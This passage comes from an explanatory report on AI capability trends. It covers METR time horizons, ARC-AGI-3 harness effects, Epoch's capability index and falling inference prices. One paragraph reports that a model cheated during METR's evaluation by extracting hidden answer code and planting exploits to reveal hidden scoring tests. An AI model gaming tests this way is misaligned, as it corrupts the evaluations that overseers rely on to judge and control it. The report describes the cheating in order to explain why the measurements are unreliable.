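| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

Remeasuring the same models lowered the estimated task lengths for early models and raised them for later ones, which made the trend line steeper. Between the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the old estimates imply a doubling every 172 days and the new ones every 151 days.

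The new tasks probably explain most of this, but not necessarily all. METR also switched testing software and retested only 14 of 33 models, so the two trends cover slightly different sets of models. When METR ran three models on the new suite under both systems to check the software, it got nearly identical horizons, such as 116 and 119 minutes for o3. The differences were larger on the old tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes under the old software and 164 under the new, although both values had wide confidence intervals.

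METR describes progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid under the new version. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which is about 20% shorter and means about 26% more doublings per year. The new figure lies within the old confidence interval, but that interval covers the variation expected from an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites overlap heavily. A shift this large after a partial change of tasks suggests that the result depends considerably on which tasks METR includes.

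Estimates for recent periods also rest on few models. *Time Horizon 1.1* counted only 11 models as state of the art. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a commentary on the revision, notes that METR's first suggestion of faster growth in 2024 came from six data points.

Part of the speed since 2024 may come from the uneven relationship between task length and difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian identified. Their flexible curve of difficulty against human time predicted held-out results better than METR's method did. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, and leading models crossed that range quickly. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour nine months later. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises almost steadily, so later doublings are easier to compare with one another.

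### How much the newest values depend on the analysis

The January figures contained an error that METR corrected on 3 March 2026. Its code had applied regularisation, a penalty on steep slopes, which made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, this made the task length at which they succeed 50% of the time look too long. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or about a month of progress if horizons double every 89 days. Since the error mostly inflated the latest points, it must also have made the January doubling times slightly too short.

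Later that month, METR's Alexander Barry tested other modeling choices in *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*. He focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. It had the longest horizon at the time, 11 hours 59 minutes, and its results were the most sensitive to these choices because they were closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

One weakness is that failures on very easy tasks can raise the estimated horizon. A failure that the curve gives a one-in-a-thousand chance lowers the log-likelihood by 6.9, while a failure at even odds lowers it by only 0.7. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore make the whole curve shallower, which moves its 50% point towards longer tasks. Barry showed this by changing Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the changed record was better, the 50%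 horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

Barry then tried curves that allow for occasional slips, and methods that assume no particular shape, such as a rolling average of success rates. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the methods, he hid one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best. His published figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6 under that method. A shared slope keeps the 50% and 80% horizons in a fixed ratio, so both would have the same doubling time.

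The human times are uncertain too. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. These errors inflate the horizons of models strong enough to solve the tasks recorded as longest, because those tasks will tend to include ones whose recorded times are too high.

Barry could not remove the noise directly, so Barry added more of it in simulations, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. The method is rough, since extra noise had no effect in some simulations and more than doubled the horizon in others. A simpler check counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours, which lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

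The largest single change came from leaving out public tasks. About 15% of the suite is available online, so developers could have trained on it. Without those tasks, most models' 50% horizons rose or fell by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. The main cause was four RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0% to 50% of its attempts at each, and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%.

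Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. RE-Bench rewards optimisation, such as making code faster, and Opus 4.6 also did well on similar problems elsewhere. The higher horizon may therefore reflect real ability, but of a fairly specific kind. Either way, a handful of tasks changed the leading model's horizon by nearly five hours.

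Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a 60-minute horizon, came out 346 days before Opus 4.6. The doubling time between them depends on which value one accepts for Opus 4.6's horizon.

| Basis for Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Doublings from 60 minutes | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 11 h 59 min | 3.6 | 97 days |
| All tasks, adjusted for noisy human times | 7 h 38 min | 2.9 | 118 days |
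| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 2.8 | 122 days |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | 2.4 | 143 days |

This illustration uses only two points and leaves out every model in between, so it is not an estimate of the trend. It also keeps the starting value at 60 minutes, which METR calculated before the March correction using all tasks.

The doubling time fitted across many models is more robust than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis from 29 November, carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either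 direction.

METR may have assigned stronger programmers to harder tasks, a possible bias that ErnestScribbler could not test. If so, the recorded times for long tasks would be shorter than an ordinary professional would need, and the newest models' horizons would be understated relative to those of older models. True growth would then be faster than METR's figures indicate.

Barry thinks task selection creates more uncertainty than any of these choices. METR's confidence intervals already allow for it, often by a factor of two in each direction, and most of his alternative results fall within them.

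### When models outgrow the tasks

A fitted curve locates the 50% point reliably only if the suite has enough tasks on both sides of it. Once a model solves most of the long tasks, its estimated horizon depends on a few remaining failures and on the assumed shape of the curve. The January expansion reduced the upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 to 2.3 times the central estimate, but METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated.

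In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours". According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays a report by The Decoder, the 95% interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, and only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. The ends of that interval are 2.7 doublings apart, or nearly 11 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR now warns that its suite cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and a point plotted at exactly 16 hours for Mythos Preview shows only the minimum METR reported.

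Cheating by the models made their time horizons even harder to measure. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal METR's hidden scoring tests. The model's measured horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

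| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | – |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for finding a bug in the test. Discarding such attempts avoids both problems, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for a strong model. The upper limit of that interval is more than five years of full-time work.

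The highest and lowest values differ by 4.6 doublings, or about 18 months of growth at one doubling every four months. METR does not regard any of them as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on other test scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That may be a sensible way to assess one model, but because the assessment relies partly on the trend, it cannot also be evidence that the trend has continued.

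The record is also missing some recent models. As of August, METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among those without a published horizon, and METR cautions readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable systems.

### The November 2026 update

METR published new results on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that AI's research abilities are also becoming more difficult to measure. In *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Newsroom America (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The human times for the new long tasks are estimates, so task length is still uncertain.

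*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of task AI can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is about 110 days, or tenfold growth a year. January's estimate was 89 days, but the task suite has changed again, so the longer doubling time doesn't show that progress has slowed.

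The new level is broadly consistent with earlier ones. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra 210 days after Claude Opus 4.6 appeared. If a working week is 40 hours, growth from Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 40 implies a doubling every 121 days. Starting from the private-task value of 7 hours 11 minutes gives 85 days. This lower value makes progress up to February look slower and progress since then look faster. The reported doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) falls between the two results, but this is only a loose check because it compares results from different task suites.

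METR also set tasks that require judgement, where no program can verify the answer. It asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. The researchers found none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newer models show signs of improvement. METR rates those such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. These ratings do not give a doubling time, because the size of the steps between them is unknown. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such work to remain difficult to establish.

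The gap probably comes from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for successful attempts, and it works best where a computer can check success immediately, as in coding and mathematics. METR's original suite consists of tasks that can be checked this way, so its doubling times describe an area where training methods are unusually effective.

### Horizons in other fields

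Kwa and colleagues found that even within technical work, models did much worse on "messier" tasks, which have less structure. METR later found similar exponential trends in other domains, but very different horizons. It expects horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, can grow at similar rates in two fields and still reach a given level years later in one of them. Suppose that its horizon in one field is a thousandth of its horizon in software, and that both double every four months. A thousandfold difference is about ten doublings, so the weaker field would reach today's software level in around 40 months. If its horizon doubled every eight months, this would take nearly seven years. Estimating when AI will reach the software level in another field requires knowing both its current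 horizon in that field and how fast that horizon is growing.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separately tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks AI can complete. It first estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8-fold a year. It later revised the estimate to 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth a year, which is close to the 6.9-fold annual growth in METR's series since 2023. Both organisations test many of the same leading models, so their results are not fully independent, but the similar growth rates make it less likely that METR's fast growth comes only from its choice of tasks. Newer models have exceeded the institute's 4.7-month trend, which could mean that growth has sped up again or that a few models made a single large jump. It will take several more releases to tell which.

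## Can benchmark scores have a doubling time?

METR's time horizon is a length of time, so it can keep doubling for as long as there are longer tasks to test. Most AI tests, or benchmarks, instead report a percentage, which can't go above 100. A score of 60% therefore can't double, however fast AI is improving. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, guessing gives about 25%, so a score can double only about twice between guessing and a perfect result.

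### Seven doublings in six months

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, found that people can solve every game. When it released the test in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

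A rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in about six months is a 125-fold increase, or seven doublings, which gives a doubling time of 26 days. Progress looks much slower when measured by the gap to a perfect score, which shrank from 99.5 percentage points to 37.3. That gap halved 1.4 times, or once every 4.2 months. Both calculations are correct, and the scores alone don't show which better reflects how much AI improved.

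The 26-day figure depends heavily on the low starting score. A rise from 0.5% to 1% counts as a doubling, just like a rise from 31% to 62%. If the best model in March had scored zero, the doubling time would be undefined.

The design of the test also makes sudden jumps likely. A model's score depends on whether it finishes and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. A small improvement that lets a model figure out the games can therefore raise its score from near zero to a high level.

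GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, but with a different harness, the software that connects the model to the games. ARC Prize's Standard harness treats every company's models alike and lets a model carry forward only the notes it has written for itself. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI built for its own models. The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter, well above its best result on the Standard harness.

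OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. News reports nonetheless compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out the mismatch and acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made the same mistake. With both models on the Standard harness, the score rose eightfold, from 7.8% to 62.7%, rather than thirteenfold as the mixed comparison suggests.

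### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark is informative for a few years at most, and often for only a few months. Weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100%, so a benchmark can rank only the models in between. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to join easy and hard benchmarks into one long scale. Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which drew on 41 benchmarks in June 2026 (Epoch AI, *Overview*).

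The index gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. A logistic curve, the same shape that METR fits to task lengths, links them:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point.

Benchmarks can be placed on one scale because some models have been tested on more than one. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.2, and a model scores 80% on the easier one and 20% on the harder one. The formula puts the model 6.9 points above the easier benchmark's difficulty and 6.9 points below the harder one's, so the benchmarks are about 14 points apart. If a second model scores 50% on the easier benchmark and a third scores 50% on the harder one, the third must be about 14 points above the second, even though they were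 never tested on the same benchmark.

In practice the slopes are unknown too, so the fit has to estimate everything at once. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit used no release dates or training compute, so it does not assume ability rises steadily over time.

The formula also shows how much the apparent speed of progress depends on the benchmark. The first two rows below use Epoch AI's figures for ARC-AGI (an earlier test from ARC Prize) and WeirdML (which gives models only a few attempts to write working code). The other two rows use invented benchmarks.

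| Benchmark | Difficulty | Slope | Score at ECI 140 | Score at ECI 150 | Growth in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | 145.4 | 0.08 | 39% | 59% | 1.5-fold |
| ARC-AGI | 145.4 | 0.21 | 25% | 72% | 2.9-fold |
| Invented, easier | 125.4 | 0.21 | 96% | 99% | 1.04-fold |
| Invented, harder | 165.4 | 0.21 | 0.5% | 3.8% | 7.9-fold |

The improvement in ability is the same in every row. Someone who saw only the easy benchmark might conclude that progress had stopped, while the hard one would suggest explosive growth.

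### What a point means

The scores alone don't determine the zero point or the unit of the scale, so whoever builds the scale has to choose them. Adding 100 to every ability and difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties while halving the slopes also leaves the predicted scores the same.

Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch AI instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between them.

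"Twice the score" has no meaning on these scales, because the zero point can be moved without changing anything about the models. GPT-5's score is 66% higher than GPT-4's on the original scale but 19% higher on the ECI, where GPT-4 scores 126. If Epoch AI had set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to zero, GPT-4's score would be negative.

Differences on this scale are more meaningful than ratios. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But this depends on the logistic curve being the right one. Under that curve, a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark counts the same as a rise from 73% to 88%. A different S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models somewhat differently.

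### Fourteen points a year

Epoch AI estimates that the highest ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The estimate is the slope of a straight line fitted to the scores of 13 models that each set a record on release, from o1-mini at 136.6 to Claude Fable 5 at 162.5 in June 2026. The line reaches 165.3 on 3 September, with a 90% range of 162 to 171 for the next record-setting model. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that day, scored 166 in Epoch AI's first estimate.

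At this pace, leading models take about 11 months to go from 20% to 80% on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, and about two and a half years on WeirdML. ARC-AGI-3 appears to be steeper still. Astra's ECI is 11 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's, and it scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 compared with 0.50% for Opus, which implies a slope of about 0.53. At that slope, leading models would go from 20% to 80% in under five months, even if the overall pace of progress stayed the same. This calculation assumes that the March and September tests were comparable and that ARC-AGI-3 measures the same ability as the rest of the index.

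Epoch AI re-estimates every model's score whenever it adds new results, so a score can change even if nobody has retested the model. Gemini 3 Pro had 154.0 points in an earlier Epoch AI analysis and 153.1 in September 2026. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about 24 days of progress. The statistical uncertainty is much larger. Claude Fable 5's 90% interval runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or about five and a half months of progress.

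The choice of benchmarks also matters, because models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test. Several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better. Adding more coding tests would therefore tend to favour Anthropic's models. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight without adding any questions.

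The choice of benchmarks can also affect whether progress appears to speed up. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), an index based only on WeirdML rose at a steady rate, while the ECI and a separate maths index both sped up. Developers can also train models to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that companies releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so these models' ECI scores may make them look closer to the leading closed models than they are.

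Epoch AI publishes separate indices for maths and software engineering, each based on a subset of the benchmarks in its general index (ECI). A maths score of 170 means that a model does as well on maths benchmarks as expected for a model with a general ECI of 170.

| Model | General ECI | Maths | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

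Which company is ahead depends on the subject. Astra leads on the general ECI but trails Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering, or about two and a half months of progress at the general ECI's rate. The subject indices cannot show whether AI as a whole is better at maths than at software, because Epoch AI scales them all to the same level as the general ECI.

### From points to doublings

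A straight line in ECI points can represent exponential growth in something else. If a quantity grows by the same factor with each point gained, it grows exponentially when the score rises by a fixed number of points each year.

A benchmark score cannot keep doubling because it cannot exceed 100%, but the odds can, because they have no upper limit. The odds are the percentage a model scores divided by the percentage it misses. At a slope of 0.21, they double with every 3.3 points of ability, which takes 2.8 months if ability rises by 14 points a year. At WeirdML's slope of 0.08, they double every 7.4 months. When scores are very low, the odds and the percentage are almost equal, so scores on a new, difficult benchmark can grow exponentially for a while.

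Time horizons can be converted in a similar way:

doubling time in months = 12 × ECI points per doubling / ECI points per year.

When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about five points corresponded to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives the same rule for the horizon at 80% success. By this rule, if the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or once every 4.3 months, and grows sevenfold each year.

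The evidence behind this kind of conversion is fairly thin. Ho and colleagues had METR horizons for roughly 26 models, judging by a footnote, and used about 60% of them to fit the relationship and the rest to check it. Their ability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks. Their formula implies about 4.5 of today's ECI points per doubling of the horizon. The paper's main text gives a doubling time of around five months for the trend studied, but a footnote using the same formula gives four.

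Comparing Epoch AI's September scores with METR's published 50% horizons gives a rough check. The two Opus horizons include METR's March correction, while the other four date from January.

| Model | ECI | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 60 minutes |
| o3 | 147.1 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 293 minutes |
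| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 719 minutes |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have the same ECI, but Opus 4.5's horizon is more than a third longer, so converting ECI to horizon is imprecise for individual models. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon doubled with every 3.7 points. The five-point rule can still be right at 80% success, because the 80% horizon has grown more slowly than the 50% horizon. It was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon in METR's original study, but almost 11 times shorter for Opus 4.5.

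Predictions for stronger models have so far been too high. In spring 2026, before METR had published a result for Claude Mythos Preview, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* used Anthropic's own version of the ECI to predict a horizon of about 40 hours at 50% success and 6 hours at 80%. METR could establish only that the 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, so the 50% prediction remains untested. Naam puts the 80% horizon at 4 hours, so the 80% prediction was too high by 0.6 of a doubling, or about two and a half months of progress. This is an imperfect test of the ECI, because Anthropic calibrated its index to a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a point on it may not equal a point on Epoch AI's.

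GPT-6 Astra is another check on the rate of 3.7 points per doubling. It scored 11 points higher than Opus 4.6, which at that rate would imply a horizon of about 90 hours. The press report on METR's November update suggests a horizon of about a working week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, each doubling took 6.3 points, although METR changed its task suite between the two measurements.

If a doubling corresponds to 3.7 to 6.3 points, a rise of 14 points a year gives a doubling time of 3.2 to 5.4 months. METR's measurements of 3.6 months and less fall in or near the lower part of that range, but they don't independently confirm it, because the conversion was fitted to METR's horizons.

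## How fast is the price of a given performance falling?

As AI improves, any fixed level of performance becomes cheaper. Epoch AI finds that the price per token of models that reach a given test score has typically fallen 50-fold a year, halving about every two months. Studies that measure the cost of a whole task mostly find slower declines, between 5-fold and 13-fold a year. Over the same years, the best model available at any given time became more expensive to run.

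### The cheapest model that qualifies

Companies charge for their models by the token. Epoch AI averages the prices of input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes, counting input tokens three times as much. To measure how fast the price of a fixed performance falls, it chooses a benchmark score, such as the 33% it assigns to the original GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. It goes through models in order of release and keeps each one that reaches the score at a lower price than any earlier model did. Then it fits a straight line to the logarithms of the prices.

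| Date | Cheapest model scoring at least 33% | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

The fitted line falls 40-fold a year, while the rate calculated from only the first and last prices is about 27-fold a year. Nearly all of the decline came in the first 14 months. Phi 4 cost almost the same as Gemini 1.5 Flash but scored 53%, 20 points above the milestone, and the method does not count that extra performance.

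Epoch AI repeated the exercise for many scores on six benchmarks. The table below shows four of these scores, with annual rates worked out from Epoch AI's fitted prices. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Milestone | Period | Price per million tokens | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU | March 2023 to October 2024 | $2.00 to $0.07 | 9-fold | 3.8 months |
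| GPT-4's score on MMLU | March 2023 to February 2025 | $37.50 to $0.18 | 16-fold | 3.0 months |
| GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond | March 2023 to December 2024 | $37.50 to $0.12 | 40-fold | 2.3 months |
| GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond | May to December 2024 | $7.50 to $0.12 | About 900-fold | 1.2 months |

The two GPT-4 rows start from the same model at the same price, but one rate is two and a half times the other. A score of 33% is not far above the 25% expected from guessing on a test with four options per question, so small, cheap models reached it early. GPT-4's 86% on MMLU was probably harder for small models to match because they store less general knowledge.

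The 900-fold rate needs more caution because it extrapolates to a full year from a 63-fold fall over seven months. The trend line also runs through only four models, the minimum that Epoch AI accepts, and one of them, Phi 4, cost an eighteenth as much as the model before it. Without Phi 4, the first and last remaining prices would imply a fall of about 29-fold a year.

The measured rate also depends on the start date. When Epoch AI removed all data from before January 2024, the median rate of price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year, a halving every 1.6 months. Rates rose overall even for performance levels that models had first reached before 2024, so new milestones don't fully explain the change. Epoch AI interprets the change as a recent acceleration but doubts whether the fastest declines will persist. Shorter series also produce more extreme annual rates, as the GPT-4o example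 shows.

Epoch AI still listed the range of 9-fold to 900-fold among its key findings in 2026. But the newest model in the price series dates from February 2025, and the series leaves out reasoning models, which generate far more tokens than other models. The range therefore reflects a market that has since changed a lot.

### From tokens to tasks

The cost of attempting a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens used. Suppose an older model costs $10 per million tokens and uses 10,000 tokens to answer a hard question, for a total of 10 cents. A newer model costs $1 per million tokens but reasons at length and uses 200,000 tokens, for a total of 20 cents. The price per token has fallen tenfold, but the task costs twice as much because it takes 20 times as many tokens.

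The newer model may still be the better buy. If the older one is right 40% of the time and the newer one 90%, a correct answer costs 25 cents from the first and 22 cents from the second. That assumes the buyer can spot a wrong answer for free, which is often untrue.

Before reasoning models, token prices were a reasonable guide to task costs. Epoch AI calculated six trends in the cost of running a whole benchmark and found that it fell at rates similar to the price per token. The largest gap was at the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, where the cost of a run fell 200-fold a year and the price per token fell 400-fold.

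In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) studied a later period, April 2024 to November 2025, and included reasoning models. They calculated each model's cost on a benchmark by multiplying the tokens it used by the lowest price any provider charged at the time. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost, then estimated how fast cost fell at a constant score.

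| Benchmark | Fall in cost per year | 90% interval | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 5.0 months |
| Mock AIME (competition maths) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 3.4 months |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 5.4 months |

The software estimate comes from 13 data points, and its interval includes a rise in cost. Including models that were never the best value cuts the central estimates to 3.8-fold, 7.0-fold and 1.6-fold.

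Gundlach and colleagues say their rates are lower than Epoch AI's because they counted all the tokens used, studied a later period and included many more models per benchmark. They still found that the rate depended strongly on the performance milestone. The cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. A newly reached score is expensive at first, so its price has more room to fall.

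Epoch AI's newest estimate, which also prices whole tasks, is that the price falls 13-fold a year, halving every 3.2 months. David Roodman and Lynette Bye reported it in September 2026, based on a study by Luke Emberson and Roodman that covers the period since 2023. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) says the study finds the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and token budget that reaches each level of performance.

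The number of tokens needed to reach a given performance can also fall quickly. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog post summarising Epoch AI data, gives an example from university-level maths. OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting matched that score with 5 million in December. If GPT-5.2 cost three times as much per token, its run would still have cost about a third as much.

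### Prices across the whole market

A buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model gets the full benefit of these declines. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured something closer to an official price index, which covers the whole market. The simplest such index tracks each model's own price from month to month. It fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, a rate that would halve prices in about ten years, because companies rarely cut the price of an existing model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

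To capture that improvement, Zhu estimated each model's capability from benchmark scores and fitted the equation

log price = constant + β × capability + month effect,

where β is the extra (log) price that buyers pay for one more unit of capability. The month effects show how the price of constant capability changes. They fell by 0.51 a year in natural logarithms, or about 40%, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The central estimate implies a halving time of 16 months.

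This rate depends on the capability scale. Six of the ten benchmarks Zhu used to put models on a common scale behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because newer models had seen the questions in training. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models but altered the distances between them. Depending on whether they were removed and how Zhu handled errors in the capability scores, the central estimate of the halving time ranged from 24 months (a rate of 0.34 a year) to 9 months (0.89 a year).

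The decline also came in bursts. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data, and the index did not fall from January to July 2026. The interval for those seven months runs from a fall of 17% to a rise of 32%, so the decline may not have stopped.

Zhu's index falls much more slowly than Epoch AI's, partly because it averages over both expensive and cheap models. But Zhu also tracked the price of the cheapest model above a fixed capability, and that fell only 1.6-fold a year for the median capability of January 2025 and 2.3-fold for the top quarter. Price per token at a fixed capability therefore seems to have fallen much more slowly since early 2025 than in Epoch AI's series, although the benchmarks and thresholds differ. Prices may have fallen faster for the most used models. For 56 models on one marketplace in 2025, the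 estimated decline was 7-fold a year without weighting by usage and 22-fold with it, with wide intervals.

The data don't show whether the price of a completed task rose or fell. Zhu's central estimates are a rise from April 2025, a steeper rise from September 2025 and a fall from March 2026, but the uncertainty interval for each includes both rises and falls. For this reason, in November 2026 Zhu withdrew a per-task result that had appeared in the August version of the paper. The series relies on token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and covers only 14 of the 87 models that Emberson and Roodman found to be the cheapest at some level of performance, so it can't test their 13-fold estimate.

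Token prices within market segments have fallen about as fast as Zhu's index. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds halving times of 1.10 years for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

| What the price buys | Data | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens from the cheapest model at a fixed score (median milestone) | To February 2025 | 50-fold | 2.1 months |
| A task at a fixed performance, by the cheapest route | Since 2023 | 13-fold | 3.2 months |
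| A benchmark run at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold | 5.2 to 3.6 months |
| Tokens at constant capability, whole market | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7-fold | 16 months |
| Tokens from an economy-tier model | 2020 to 2026 | 1.9-fold | 13 months |
| Tokens from the same model | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.07-fold | About 10 years |

### The best model of the day costs more

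These rates describe performance that has already been achieved. Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running whichever model held the record, and on their three benchmarks it rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, doubling every 3 to 8 months. Each estimate rests on only the five to seven models that set records on that benchmark.

The two trends are compatible. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly higher score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 at its highest setting on ARC-AGI in 2024. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues found, the same performance would cost between $30 and $120 per task two years later.

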